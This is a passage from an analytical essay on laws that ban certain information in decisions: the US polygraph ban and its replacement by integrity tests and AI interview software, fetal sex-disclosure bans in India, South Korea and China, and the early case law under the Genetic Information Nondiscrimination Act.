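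These errors matter more in screening because most applicants are honest. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a chain of shops, 50 of them would steal, and the polygraph works as well as it did on average in the criminal cases. The examiners would flag 43 of the 50 thieves and 181 of the 950 honest applicants. If the chain rejected everyone flagged, fewer than one in five of the 224 rejected people would be thieves. If only ten of the 1,000 applicants would steal, about 4 percent of the rejected people would be thieves. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When few people in a group have a trait, most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate test do not have it.

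An employer with plenty of applicants might not mind turning away honest people. In the first case, rejecting those 224 people would cut the share of thieves from 5 percent of all applicants to less than 1 percent of those who remained. But 181 of the people rejected would be honest, and some of them might fail the same test at the next shop.

### What the 1988 act forbids

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act defines a lie detector mainly by how people use it. The definition covers the polygraph, the voice stress analyzer, two other named machines and "any other similar device" that someone uses to give a diagnostic opinion on a person's honesty. A machine that records breathing and heart rate in a sleep clinic is therefore not a lie detector, but it could become one if an employer used it to judge whether a worker was honest.

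The Labor Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), treat voice stress analysis more strictly. They cover any system whose makers claim it detects tension in a speaker's voice, even if nobody uses it to give an opinion on honesty.

An employer may not require, request or even suggest that a worker or applicant take a lie detector test. It may not ask about or use the results of a test that someone else gave, or punish anyone for refusing one. The rules also forbid bluffing, such as attaching someone to a machine with no intention of reading the results, leaving a machine in the interrogation room, or hinting that one might be used. Otherwise, employers could have kept collecting confessions without running any tests.

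The rules also prevent employers from using the police to get around the ban. A company that reports a theft may let officers test a worker on its premises, but it may not pay for the test or receive information from it.

Congress allowed several exemptions:

- Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees, and federal agencies may test some contractors' staff in defense and intelligence work.
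- Some security firms, such as armored-car and guard companies, may test applicants for sensitive posts.
- Companies authorized to make or distribute controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to them. They may test current employees only as part of an ongoing investigation.
- Any private employer may ask a worker to take a test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft. The worker must have had access to the property, and the employer must have a reasonable suspicion and explain it in writing before the test.

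The last exemption does not let an employer test its staff to find out whether anyone has been stealing. The exemptions for private employers cover only the polygraph, so those employers may never use a voice stress analyzer. Even under an exemption, an employer cannot fire or reject someone because of the chart alone. The examiner must spend at least 90 minutes on each test and may give no more than five a day, which makes mass screening slow and expensive.

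The government exemption is hard to defend on scientific grounds. OTA wrote its 1983 review because the Reagan administration wanted to test more federal employees. Spies are much rarer than dishonest shop assistants, so at the same accuracy, a larger share of the people flagged in a search for spies would be innocent. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gave the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. A better defense of the exemption is that one missed spy can do far more harm than one dishonest cashier, so a government may accept more false accusations.

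The Labor Department can fine employers who break the law, and workers and applicants can sue them. The act sets a minimum, so states can pass stricter laws.

### What happened to private testing

Private companies appear to have largely stopped routine polygraph screening, but nobody seems to have published a count of private tests since 1988 to compare with the earlier two million. The Labor Department's case records list only the violations its investigators found, so they don't show how many employers still test people unlawfully.

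The best reason to believe the ban worked is that employers would struggle to hide a violation. A polygraph test requires an examiner, a machine and a person who knows they are being tested. Employers must also display a notice about the act where workers and applicants can see it. Someone who is tested therefore knows enough to complain, whereas an applicant rejected because of her credit file or DNA may never learn the reason.

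Isolated violations still reach the courts. CDF Labor Law's *Employer's Use of Lie Detectors Can Lead to Wrongful Termination Claim* (2025) describes a suit by Steven McDoniel, an assistant grower, against Kavry Management. A California appeals court held for the first time that breaking the state's own ban on mandatory polygraph tests can support a claim for wrongful termination. The case arose from a dispute with one worker, not from screening every applicant.

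### Integrity tests as a substitute

The Labor Department's definition of a lie detector excludes written and oral honesty tests, "machine-scored or otherwise", as well as handwriting analysis and drug tests. An employer that could no longer use a polygraph to ask about past thefts could therefore ask the same questions in a written test.

An estimated 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses were using integrity tests by the time OTA published *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), mostly to hire people such as shop clerks and convenience store staff. The tests had existed since the 1920s, but OTA reported that the 1988 ban had boosted their development and marketing, and that it was widely believed to have renewed interest in them. This is weaker evidence than a measured effect, because employers also had other reasons to use the tests: they were cheap to score, and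 businesses worried about being sued by people harmed by an employee the business should not have hired.

Some integrity tests have an obvious purpose, with questions about how honest applicants are or whether taking small items home from work is stealing. In others, personality questions such as "how often do you blush?" or "do you make your bed?" disguise the purpose. Publishers of both kinds judge their tests by whether they reduce theft and other misconduct, such as lateness and abuse of sick leave.

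OTA examined studies in which employers tested people, hired all of them regardless of the score, and later recorded who had been caught stealing. These results came from several studies with different tests and workplaces:

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| All employees: later caught stealing | 2% to 10% |
| Those who passed the test: later caught stealing | Less than 1% to 6% |
| Those who failed the test: apparently did not steal | 73% to 97% |
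| All employees: test result did not match their later record | 18% to 63% |

Integrity tests show the same pattern as the polygraph. They may help predict who will steal, but most of the people who failed them were never caught stealing. Other research showed that between 30 and 60 percent of people who take an integrity test fail it, so an employer who uses one needs many more applicants than jobs.

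Publishers objected that these figures exaggerated the errors, because employers do not catch most thieves and some people counted as wrongly failed may have been stealing undetected. This is a fair point, but some of those who passed may also have been stealing undetected. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower, depending on which group was better at avoiding detection.

They also argued for judging the tests on a wider range of misconduct, which is easier to observe than theft. Studies of this kind found correlations between test scores and misconduct of 0.16 to 0.62, with all but two below 0.35. A correlation of 0.35 means the scores account for about 12 percent of the variation in behavior. In three studies that gave enough detail, 18 to 29 percent of the people employers later fired for cause had passed the test.

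The publishers also argued that every hiring method makes mistakes, and that interviews and credit checks make more than integrity tests do. OTA found too little research to compare them. It also pointed out that integrity tests could unfairly reject the same honest person again and again if their scores are consistent, as publishers claimed. Different interviewers make different mistakes, so an honest person who fails one interview may pass the next. Someone who stole as a teenager and has since reformed would still have to answer yes when a test asks about past theft.

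Publishers replied that employers benefit from less theft even if they reject many honest people. This may be true, but it does not help the honest people Congress had been trying to protect.

OTA concluded that the research did not support the claim that integrity tests reliably predict dishonesty at work, though it did not rule the claim out either. Most of the studies came from the tests' publishers, and independent researchers had not repeated them. Two teams of scholars who had reviewed the research in depth were cautiously optimistic about its quality, and one noted that the studies had improved over the previous five years. Later work supported OTA's caution about publishers' studies. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues, combined the results of 104 studies. The average correlation between test scores and job performance was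 0.27 in studies by publishers but 0.12 in studies by researchers with no ties to them. The tests predicted misconduct better, with an average correlation of 0.32.

How well the polygraph ban worked therefore depends on its purpose. It spared applicants an intimidating examination, and integrity tests did not bring that back. It did less to protect honest applicants from losing jobs because of unreliable predictions, since employers can also reject them based on a questionnaire, and applicants are then less likely to find out why.

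### AI interviews and the Massachusetts law

Massachusetts law is broader than the federal law. It covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or give a diagnostic opinion on honesty. The words "written examination" cover the questionnaires that the federal rules leave out. The state also bars employers from avoiding the law by testing applicants in another state.

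Since 1986, job application forms in Massachusetts have had to include a notice that lie detector tests are unlawful. Kokodis and Melnick, in *Massachusetts Employers*, report that lawsuits under the law were rare until 2023, when one job applicant's claim led to many more. Many concern only the missing notice, which is easy to prove because every applicant sees the same form. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in a warning to employers titled *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025), describes a growing number of class actions. A successful plaintiff can recover at least $500 per violation, so a form without the notice can become expensive if thousands of people have filled it in.

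Brendan Baker brought the 2023 suit after applying for a supply chain job at the pharmacy chain CVS. According to the court's opinion, published on FindLaw as *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, he alleged that CVS had him record answers to questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" on software from a company called HireVue. He alleged that a second company, Affectiva, used AI to analyze applicants' facial expressions, eye contact and voice, and that HireVue then sent CVS a score for each person. He also alleged that HireVue had advertised that it could help with "lie detection" and screen out "embellishers". The Massachusetts law applies whether or not a lie detector works.

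In February 2024, Judge Patti Saris let the case go ahead, but she did not decide whether the HireVue interview was a lie detector test. CVS had not challenged that part of the claim. It argued only that Baker could not sue over the missing notice, partly because he had suffered no concrete harm, which the Supreme Court's *TransUnion* decision requires in federal court. Saris disagreed because Baker alleged that he would have refused the interview if he had known it was a lie detector test, and she reasoned that the notice would have made him look at it more critically. The parties reached a tentative settlement in July 2024, as the trade news site HR Dive reported, so no court ruled on the software.

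A different judge reached that question in October 2025, in a case brought by Mozart Saint Cyr, who had also sat a HireVue interview, for a job at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Judge Brian Murphy dismissed the lie detector claim because Saint Cyr had shown at most that the software could judge honesty, and had not given enough reason to believe that JPMorgan used it to do so. HireVue tailors its scoring to each employer, and an employer might want to measure many other things. On this reasoning, a tool's capability matters only as evidence of the employer's purpose. According to the extracts in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), Murphy wrote that an IQ test would probably break the law if an employer believed that people with certain IQs were deceitful and used the test to find them.

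A ban based on purpose suits general-purpose AI better than one based on capability. A frontier model will give an opinion on whether a job applicant sounds honest if asked, so a ban based on capability could cover every employer that uses such a model to read applications. A ban based on purpose covers only employers that ask for that opinion, and it applies to new tools without any change in the law.

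The disadvantage is that an applicant usually cannot see what the employer asked for. The employer and the software company hold the settings and scores, and a plaintiff generally cannot demand them until a judge allows the case to proceed. Under Murphy's ruling, the plaintiff needs some evidence of purpose to get that far.

Saint Cyr appealed. *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026) reported that the judges seemed doubtful of his claim when they heard arguments on July 28, 2026.

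Two decisions from February 2026 suggest that a lie detector suit might be allowed to continue if the employer told applicants it was checking for dishonesty, but not if it only told them to answer honestly. *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims* (Manganis, 2026) reports that a judge in a suit against AT&T rejected the argument that telling applicants to answer an assessment honestly makes it a lie detector test. Less than two weeks later, Judge William Young let Justin Korn's suit against Amazon continue. Korn had taken a "workstyle assessment", which asked applicants to rate statements about habits such as planning and persistence. According to *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), his complaint cited Amazon's warning that it looked for "suspicious behavior", including fabrication, and that this could affect a person's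 applications.

Young decided only that the claim was plausible. Amazon may still show that it was looking for people who cheated on the assessment by copying or getting help, which is quite different from judging whether they are honest.

Employers can respond by describing their hiring tools more carefully. The Employer Handbook's *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise?*, an employment lawyer's blog post on a ruling that matches Korn's case, advises them not to describe personality or workstyle tools as verifying truthfulness, and to review what the tools are said to measure. An employer that follows only the first piece of advice could keep the same software and leave the next plaintiff with less evidence. Spokeo similarly hoped that a disclaimer would take its profiles outside the credit reporting law.

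Claims about the missing notice do not require proof of purpose, but courts have still required applicants to show harm. Murphy held that without a valid lie detector claim, Saint Cyr had no concrete injury that a federal court could consider, and he sent the notice claim back to state court. In late 2025 a state judge dismissed several class actions over missing notices because the applicants had not shown harm. Joshua Robbins, an employment lawyer quoted by Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly (2025), thinks the dismissals contradict the plain wording of the law and may encourage employers to leave the notice out.

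No court appears to have decided whether the federal act covers AI interview software. Under the rules, the answer depends on what the software analyzes. A program that measures stress in an applicant's voice falls under the strict rule on voice stress analysis, and one that judges honesty from facial movements could count as a "similar device". But if a language model rates an applicant's honesty from a transcript of the interview, the employer could argue that this is a machine-scored oral honesty test, which the rules don't cover. The EU avoids part of this problem by banning most emotion recognition at work, whatever the employer's purpose.

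## Case history: bans on revealing the sex of a fetus

A ban on revealing the sex of a fetus is much harder to enforce than the ban on lie detectors at work. Unlike a worker given an illegal polygraph test, a pregnant woman who learns the sex during a scan has often asked to know, and the doctor who tells her may be the only other witness.

Ultrasound also has medical uses that no government would give up, such as checking the position of the fetus and looking for malformations. From about the fourth month, the same image often shows the genitals, so the doctor learns the sex without an extra test and can reveal it with a word or a nod.

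Lawmakers in South Korea, India and China banned revealing the sex of a fetus because parents were using the information to abort female fetuses. Many families wanted a son to carry on the family name or support his parents in old age, and in India a daughter's marriage could mean paying a dowry. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a handbook for Indian doctors, quotes a pitch clinics used: "Spend only Rs. 500 now, save Rs. 500,000 (on dowry) later."

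### What the three laws forbid

South Korea amended its Medical Service Act in November 1987 to forbid medical staff to reveal the sex of a fetus at any stage of pregnancy. The government could suspend a doctor's license for breaking the rule, and prosecutors could bring charges. The ban did not punish parents who asked. The Korean Medical Association later complained that this was unfair.

China's Law on Maternal and Infant Health Care, passed in October 1994, forbids identifying the sex of a fetus by technical means unless there is a medical need. Medical staff who break this rule face punishment and, in serious cases, can lose the right to practice.

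India's law is the most detailed. The government barred sex tests in public hospitals in 1978, but private clinics could still sell them. The state of Maharashtra banned them in private clinics in 1988. The Parliament of India's *Pre-Conception & Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, 1994* (1994) took effect nationally in January 1996. It allows prenatal tests only to look for certain conditions, such as chromosomal abnormalities, and forbids using them to determine sex. Clinicians may not tell the woman or her relatives the fetus's sex "by words, signs or in any other manner".

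Under the Indian act, a doctor or clinic owner faces up to three years in prison for a first offense and up to five for a later one. A convicted doctor also comes off the medical register, for five years after a first offense and permanently after a later one. A husband or relative who seeks a sex test can also go to prison. Courts must presume, unless someone proves otherwise, that the husband or a relative forced the pregnant woman to have the test, and a woman who was forced does not face the penalty for seeking one.

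### Registering the machines

By 2001 the law did not seem to be working. That year's census counted 927 girls for every 1,000 boys under seven, down from 945 in 1991. The usual range is about 950 to 970. Two Indian health organizations and the researcher Sabu George had already asked the Supreme Court to make the government enforce the act. In December 2001 the court ordered nine companies to list the ultrasound machines they had sold in the previous five years. Officials put about 11,200 machines into a database and sent the addresses to the states so the states could prosecute unregistered clinics. In January 2002 the court ordered officials to seize machines in use without registration.

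Parliament amended the act along the same lines in 2003. Every place with a machine that can show fetal sex, including a van with a portable scanner, must now register, and nobody may sell such a machine to an unregistered buyer. The duty not to reveal the sex used to apply only to the people carrying out the tests and now applies to everyone. Clinics must keep a record of every scan of a pregnant woman. The woman must declare that she does not want to know the sex, and the doctor must certify on each report that he or she neither detected nor disclosed it, although an ordinary scan may make it obvious.

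Inspectors can't hear what a doctor tells a patient in private, but these rules let them check whether a machine is registered and a form is complete. The act treats a gap in the scan record as a breach of the ban itself unless the person who did the scan proves otherwise. In June 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed this reading in a case about a Maharashtra scanning center, holding that blanks in the form are not trivial clerical errors (Supreme Court Observer's *Deficiencies under PCPNDT Act, 1994* (2026)). The disadvantage is that a careless doctor who never told anyone the sex can face the same charge as one who sells the information.

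### The enforcement record in India

The number of cases rose after the amendment. By March 2006, 28,422 facilities had registered and the authorities had filed 384 cases, some for revealing the sex and others for missing records or registration. By March 2020 they had filed 4,641, according to a government answer to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2020). Two-thirds were still pending. Courts had convicted in 607 of the 1,534 cases they had completed, or about 40 percent. ThePrint's *145 doctors have lost licences since 1994 ban on pre-natal sex selection* reports that total convictions rose from 271 in 2015 to 713 in 2023.

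These numbers are small for the size of the industry. An earlier government answer to the Parliament of India listed 206 convictions and 50,743 registered facilities, or about one conviction for every 250 facilities.

Enforcement also varies widely between states. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act* (2024) lists 615 new cases over about three years. Four northern states, Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Haryana and Bihar, accounted for 419, and 15 states and territories reported none. Rajasthan filed the most cases, 158, but won only three convictions in that period. Since most cases take years, those convictions probably came from older cases.

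### How people got around the bans

In India, some providers took portable ultrasound machines and kits for sampling the fluid around the fetus to villages that had few other health services, which is why the 2003 amendment mentions vehicles and portable equipment. Between 1988 and 1996, couples in Maharashtra could also visit a clinic across the state border, because no national ban yet applied.

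South Korean doctors hinted at the sex of a fetus. *Why are Koreans not told their baby's sex?*, an article on the Korean news portal Daum, lists phrases that meant a girl, such as "You should buy pink shoes" or a remark that the fetus resembled its mother. If a doctor refused to hint, the woman could try another, and expectant mothers shared tips online about which doctors would talk. Hur Da-hee, an office worker, understood from her doctor at 16 weeks that she was having a girl and bought baby things to match, but five weeks later she learned that it was a boy.

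Blood tests have made these bans easier to evade. Fragments of fetal DNA circulate in the mother's blood, and a laboratory can use them to determine the sex at about ten weeks, when ultrasound can't yet reliably distinguish boys from girls and an abortion is simpler. South Korean laboratories left the sex out of the results they sent to doctors, so some women bought test kits from abroad. The ban didn't cover this because it applied only to medical staff. The Indian act covers any test of a pregnant woman's blood for genetic conditions, including the newer method, but Indian inspectors can't search a foreign laboratory.

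### Whether India's ban led to more births of girls

The share of girls among young children in India kept falling after 1996, so most Indians assume that the act failed. But the act could still have helped if the share would otherwise have fallen further. Nandi and Deolalikar (2013), in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?*, tested this by comparing places where the law was new with Maharashtra, which already had a similar ban. Any effect of the national act should have appeared mainly outside Maharashtra. They matched census records from 1991 and 2001 for more than half a million villages and about 1,500 towns.

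| Villages | Girls per 1,000 boys, 1991 | Girls per 1,000 boys, 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra (ban since 1988) | 966.7 | 938.3 | −28.4 |
| Neighboring states (ban since 1996) | 969.6 | 962.1 | −7.5 |

The number of girls per 1,000 boys fell in both groups, but the drop was smaller by about 21 in the neighboring states. After adjusting for literacy, caste, local services and other differences, Nandi and Deolalikar estimated that the act added 14 to 26 girls per 1,000 boys, depending on which villages they compared. They also estimated that at least 106,000 more girls under seven were alive in rural India in 2001 than would have been without the act.

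Their result for villages next to the Maharashtra border was smaller and not statistically significant. They suggest that couples in Maharashtra had been crossing the border for tests. If so, the 1996 act cut off tests for couples on both sides, so comparing the two sides would show little difference. In towns, the effect was significant only when they compared Maharashtra with the whole country.

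The main weakness of this design is that it depends on one state. If the number of girls relative to boys fell faster in Maharashtra in the 1990s for a local reason, such as a quicker spread of private clinics, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to the law in other states. Nandi and Deolalikar checked whether the two groups had followed similar trends earlier, and concede that the evidence is "not fully conclusive". Subramanian and Selvaraj (2009), whom they cite, used five national surveys and found no significant change in the odds of a boy being born after 1996. Even if the estimate is right, the effect is modest. Maharashtra had a ban in force for the whole decade, and its ratio still fell by 28 girls per 1,000 boys.

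*Missing Girls in India*, based on a century of hospital births, is weaker evidence against the law. It found 865 girls per 1,000 boys in 2005, compared with 855 in the decade before the law took effect, and concluded that the law had little impact. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the ratio would have been lower without the law.

Family size complicates every study that uses the sex ratio. Dubuc and Sivia (2018) showed mathematically in *Is sex ratio at birth an appropriate measure of prenatal sex selection?* that the ratio can become more skewed even as fewer couples select for sex. Suppose families in a district have 4,000 babies, and 100 couples abort a girl and later have a boy. That gives about 2,150 boys and 1,850 girls, or 116 boys per 100 girls. If families then have only 2,000 babies and 80 couples do the same, the ratio rises to about 123. Indian families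 were getting smaller throughout this period, so the falling share of girls overstates how badly the law did.

Economists at Ashoka University in India used a comparison that does not depend on the overall ratio. Indian parents rarely select the sex of a first child but are much more likely to do so after having a daughter. An effective ban should therefore lead to more girls among the later children of couples whose first child was a girl. *Banning sex-selective abortion has unintended effects on the health and education* (Sharma, 2023) reports this increase and no change in the sex ratio of firstborns. A general change in a state would not easily explain this pattern, so this is the better evidence that the law had an effect. The assumption about first children may not hold perfectly, since a 1998 survey of 1.1 million households found only 871 girls per 1,000 boys among first births. The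 ratio for second births after a girl was much lower, at 759.

The extra girls often grew up in families that had wanted a boy. Sharma found that health and schooling got worse for children in the families most affected by the ban, and that the gap between boys and girls widened. This was partly because couples who could not choose a son kept having children until they had one, which left less for each child. Dasgupta and Sharma found that programs aimed at parents' attitudes reduced this harm. The act partly achieved Parliament's aim, but the preference for sons that had created the demand for tests remained.

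### Why South Korea's ratio returned to normal

In 1990, three years after South Korea's ban, 116.5 boys were born there for every 100 girls. By 2022 the figure was 104.7, close to the natural ratio of about 105. This is the fullest recovery in any of the three countries, so it matters whether the ban caused it.

The South Korean ban covered the whole country from the start, so researchers can't compare regions as they did in India. Park and Cho argued in 1995 that restrictions the government imposed in 1990 had been effective, and it is plausible that doctors who saw colleagues lose their licenses became more careful.

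Woojin Chung and Monica Das Gupta later compared national surveys from 1991 and 2003 and found that the preference for sons had dropped sharply. They attributed nearly three-quarters of the drop to a change in attitudes across the whole population, and the rest to growth in the number of educated and urban people. By their account, the sex ratio kept rising for a time after the preference began to weaken, because better technology made it easier for parents to act on that preference.

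The best evidence on this question comes from the ban's last years. Doctors were hinting freely and nobody was prosecuting them, so a couple who wanted to abort a girl could have found out the sex. South Korea also stopped punishing abortion in January 2021. Yet the ratio of boys to girls at birth in 2022 was the lowest since 1990. This shows that South Koreans no longer needed the ban, but it may still have been useful in the 1990s, when many of them wanted sons badly enough to abort a daughter.

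China's record is harder to interpret. Its censuses found about 111 boys born per 100 girls in 1990, about 118 in 2010 and about 111 in 2020. The ratio got worse for years under the ban. By the time it improved, the government had ended the one-child policy, which had pressured couples to make sure their only child was a boy. Das Gupta (2017), in *Is banning sex-selection the best approach for reducing prenatal discrimination?*, concluded that even China's very intensive enforcement had mixed effects, and that bans in all three countries were hard to implement and had limited impact.

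### The South Korean court decisions

South Korea's Constitutional Court considered the ban twice. The complainants in its *Case on the Prohibition of Revealing the Sex of a Fetus* (2008) were a father whose obstetrician had refused to tell him the sex and an obstetrician whose license had been suspended for telling a patient. The court accepted the aim of the ban but held that it went too far by covering late pregnancy, when an abortion was no longer possible. It left the provision in place until legislators could rewrite it, and in 2009 they allowed doctors to reveal the sex after 32 weeks.

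Expectant parents, some of them lawyers, then challenged the 32-week limit, and on February 28, 2024, the court struck it down by six votes to three. According to the reasoning quoted in a Korean legal newspaper (Kim Myung-hoon 2024), the majority accepted that the ban could have been justified when the sex ratio was badly skewed and the law against abortion was not enough to stop selection. But it found that the preference for sons had clearly declined, and that since 2014 the ratio had been normal even for third and later children, among whom selection had once been most common. A 2021 government survey also found no meaningful link between abortion and the sex of the fetus. The majority therefore saw no good reason to keep treating telling parents the sex as the first step toward an abortion.

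The judges also relied on the enforcement record. Many parents learned the sex before 32 weeks, but the prosecution service told the court that nobody had been referred for prosecution or charged in ten years. The majority called the provision a dead letter and attributed the normal sex ratio at birth to changed values. It reasoned that because the ban no longer protected fetuses, keeping parents from information about their own child was unjustified.

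The three dissenters thought that some parents might still abort a fetus because of its sex, and that the court should not remove the only safeguard all at once. They would have kept the provision in force while legislators moved the 32-week limit earlier. Their argument is less persuasive because no one was enforcing the limit. In December 2024 the National Assembly deleted the provision from the Medical Service Act, with 280 votes in favor and six abstentions, according to *Pink?* in The Asia Business Daily.

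## Case history: the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act

During GINA's first ten years, no worker won a reported federal case by showing that an employer had acted on a genetic test the worker had chosen to take. South Korea's Constitutional Court treated a similar gap, ten years without a prosecution, as a sign that the country's ban on revealing fetal sex no longer had any practical effect. But workers did win GINA cases against employers that asked about illnesses in their families, because the law forbids asking for that information as well as using it.

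### Two titles and a ban on asking

Title I of the act bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide who can have a policy or what it costs, and from asking for it in order to set prices. Congress wrote Title I as amendments to older insurance laws and left enforcement to the agencies that already administered them, so in most cases a customer cannot sue.

Title II applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programs. It covers every stage of a job, and the EEOC's *What You Should Know* lists hiring, firing, pay, assignments, promotions, layoffs, training and benefits. Workers can sue under Title II, but they must first file a charge with the EEOC.

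Both titles protect information about a person's genetic tests, relatives' genetic tests, and diseases that have appeared in relatives. This covers relatives up to the fourth degree, such as great-great-grandparents and the children of first cousins. Title II also covers the genetic information of a fetus or embryo, and the fact that someone asked for a genetic test.

This definition does not require the information to predict an illness. Some House members objected and wanted the act to cover only predictive information, but Congress kept the broader wording. As written, the act therefore covers paternity and ancestry tests, and a grandmother's broken hip if that counts as a disorder.

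The act's most unusual feature is its ban on asking for genetic information, which an employer breaks even if the applicant refuses to answer. An employer usually sees an applicant's race, sex and approximate age at the interview, so older discrimination laws mainly control how employers use that knowledge. Employers cannot see an applicant's genes, so Congress could try to keep genetic information from them entirely.

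Congress allowed employers to acquire genetic information in six situations:

- They learn it by accident, for example in conversation.
- They collect it through a voluntary wellness program.
- They need it to process a request for medical leave.
- They come across it in a public source, such as a newspaper obituary.
- They monitor the effects of toxic substances on workers.
- They run a DNA laboratory for law enforcement and need staff samples to detect contamination.

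An employer that acquires the information in one of these ways must still keep it confidential and may not base a decision on it.

### What the act leaves out

The Act does not stop insurers from using genetic information when they sell life, disability or long-term care insurance. *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients* (2025) notes that 51 percent of Americans had life insurance in 2024, and that several states have passed or are considering laws to fill this gap in the Act. Florida barred all three kinds of insurer from using genetic test results in 2020.

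GINA also does not apply to employers with fewer than 15 workers, according to *Cancer Genetic Predisposition and Clinical Applications* (2026), a medical review. Nor does it apply to schools, landlords or banks. In 2012 a California school district told a boy to change schools because he carried genetic markers for cystic fibrosis, although he did not have the disease. By then California had passed its own law, which extends protection to housing, mortgage lending and emergency services.

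The act also leaves a gap once a predicted disease appears, because it covers a person's risk of illness but not the illness itself. A woman who sued the City of Chicago said that her psychosis was a symptom of Huntington's disease, and the judge held that this argument defeated her GINA claim. Someone in her position has to rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which generally requires an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. An early symptom may not meet that standard, leaving a worker unprotected by either law.

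GINA also does not allow disparate impact claims. Some genes associated with height may also raise the risk of heart disease, so a height requirement could screen out people with those genes. An applicant could challenge the requirement under GINA only if the employer had chosen it for that purpose. Congress postponed the question by ordering a commission to convene in May 2014, six years after the act passed, and advise on whether to allow such claims. The commission had not convened by early 2019, and it does not appear to have met since.

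### The first 184 decisions

Areheart and Roberts (2019), in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*, reviewed every federal decision they could find on a GINA claim. They searched two legal databases for the act's name in decisions from November 21, 2009, when Title II took effect, to June 17, 2018. Every case fell under Title II, because Title I gives customers no explicit right to sue.

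| Stage of the review | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases that mentioned the act | 288 |
| Decisions that considered a claim under it | 184 |
| Decisions with a plausible claim | 77 |
| Separate cases behind those 77 decisions | 48 |
| Cases with a result in the worker's favor | 12 |
| Favorable results, leaving out procedural wins and unresolved claims | 5 |

In about 60 percent of the 184 decisions, the worker had alleged nothing that could count as genetic discrimination. Typically, someone had complained to the EEOC about race or sex discrimination and then sued under every federal discrimination law available. Even among the 48 plausible cases, several workers argued that "genetic" covered anything biological, including race, allergies and HIV, but judges rejected these arguments.

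Among the 48 cases, 26 plaintiffs sued after losing their jobs. Very few sued because an employer had failed to hire them, as is common in discrimination law. Twelve cases included a claim that the employer had unlawfully asked for genetic information, and seven included a claim that it had disclosed the information. In five cases, the employer had taken no obvious action against the worker, so the suit was about privacy alone.

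Areheart and Roberts report that none of the plaintiffs had chosen to take a DNA test, though two cases in their footnotes complicate this slightly. In one, the plaintiff lost her job the day after a genetic test, before her employer could have known the result. In the other, the judge found it implausible that the employer had acted on test results. Both claims failed, so it is safer to say that nobody succeeded with a claim based on a DNA test they had chosen to take.

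Discrimination claims are hard to win because the worker must show that the employer knew the genetic information and acted on it. In one federal appeals case, a staffing agency had ended a temporary worker's assignment after she missed work because of breast cancer. She had told people at work that the disease ran in her family. The court accepted that the agency had this information but said linking it to the decision would require "rank speculation".

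Proving that an employer asked a question is much easier. The fire department in Moraine, Ohio, required annual physicals with a questionnaire that asked about heart disease in the family. A firefighter refused the physical, lost his job and sued. The city replied that the doctor had added the question. In 2015 the judge held that this made no difference, because a doctor who examines workers for an employer acts as its agent and the EEOC's rules require employers to tell such doctors not to collect family history.

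The best-known GINA case, *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics* (2015), involved DNA tests that were not medical. Someone was repeatedly defecating in a Georgia warehouse run by Atlas, and the company had two workers give cheek swabs so their DNA could be compared with the feces. The tests cleared both workers, and they sued. Atlas argued that Congress had meant to cover only tests for a tendency to disease. The judge rejected that argument because the text of the act has no such limit, and a jury awarded the workers $2.2 million. They could not collect most of it because federal law caps punitive and emotional-distress damages in these cases at $300,000 a person, even for the largest employers.

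Other judges have read the definition to cover only information that helps predict a person's own health. In *Poore v. Peterbilt of Bristol* (2012), a man claimed that his employer had fired him because his wife had multiple sclerosis. The judge dismissed his GINA claim, reasoning that her illness had no bearing on his own risk. He also held that a wife is not a family member under the act, although the EEOC's rules include dependents by marriage. A judge in Alabama later rejected a claim by a woman whose mother had AIDS, because the daughter was not at risk of catching it from her.

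Areheart and Roberts think *Lowe* was decided correctly and *Poore* was not. The bill's history supports them, since legislators knew the definition went beyond prediction and passed it anyway. The *Poore* reading also has a practical disadvantage. If only predictive family history counts, an employer can defend an intrusive question by arguing about heredity, and a worker who wants to refuse has to know some genetics. However, the EEOC has described the act as mainly concerned with people whom employers expect to become ill, which gives the *Poore* reading some support.

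### What the missing cases mean

A review of court decisions can show how judges read a law and which claims succeed, but it is much less useful for estimating how often employers break the law. Few disputes reach a judge, many of those that do end without a published decision, and workers who settle usually agree to keep quiet. The lack of cases about genetic test results could therefore have several explanations.

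One possibility is that the act deterred employers from using genetic tests by exposing them to lawsuits. As Roberts warned in 2010, nobody could tell whether this had happened or the danger had never existed.

Another explanation is ignorance, which Karen Rothenberg had suggested to Congress as a reason for the lack of earlier cases. Few Americans have heard of GINA. Areheart and Roberts also found cases in which workers suspected discrimination but could not show that the person who dismissed them had known anything about their genes.

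The simplest explanation for the lack of cases is that employers had little demand for genetic tests and few results to look at. Before GINA, thirty-four states had laws against genetic discrimination in employment, and none of those laws had produced a reported case. The lack of cases therefore began before the federal act, so it is hard to credit GINA with most of it. Relatively few healthy people had taken genetic tests for disease risk by 2018, and an employer that wanted to avoid medical costs had easier clues, such as age, weight and sick leave.

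Lack of demand is probably the main reason, but the evidence does not rule out the others. The cases about requests are weak evidence against deterrence. They show that employers went on asking about family history for years after the ban, but a company may keep an old medical form out of carelessness and still be too cautious to buy a DNA test.

### Charges at the EEOC

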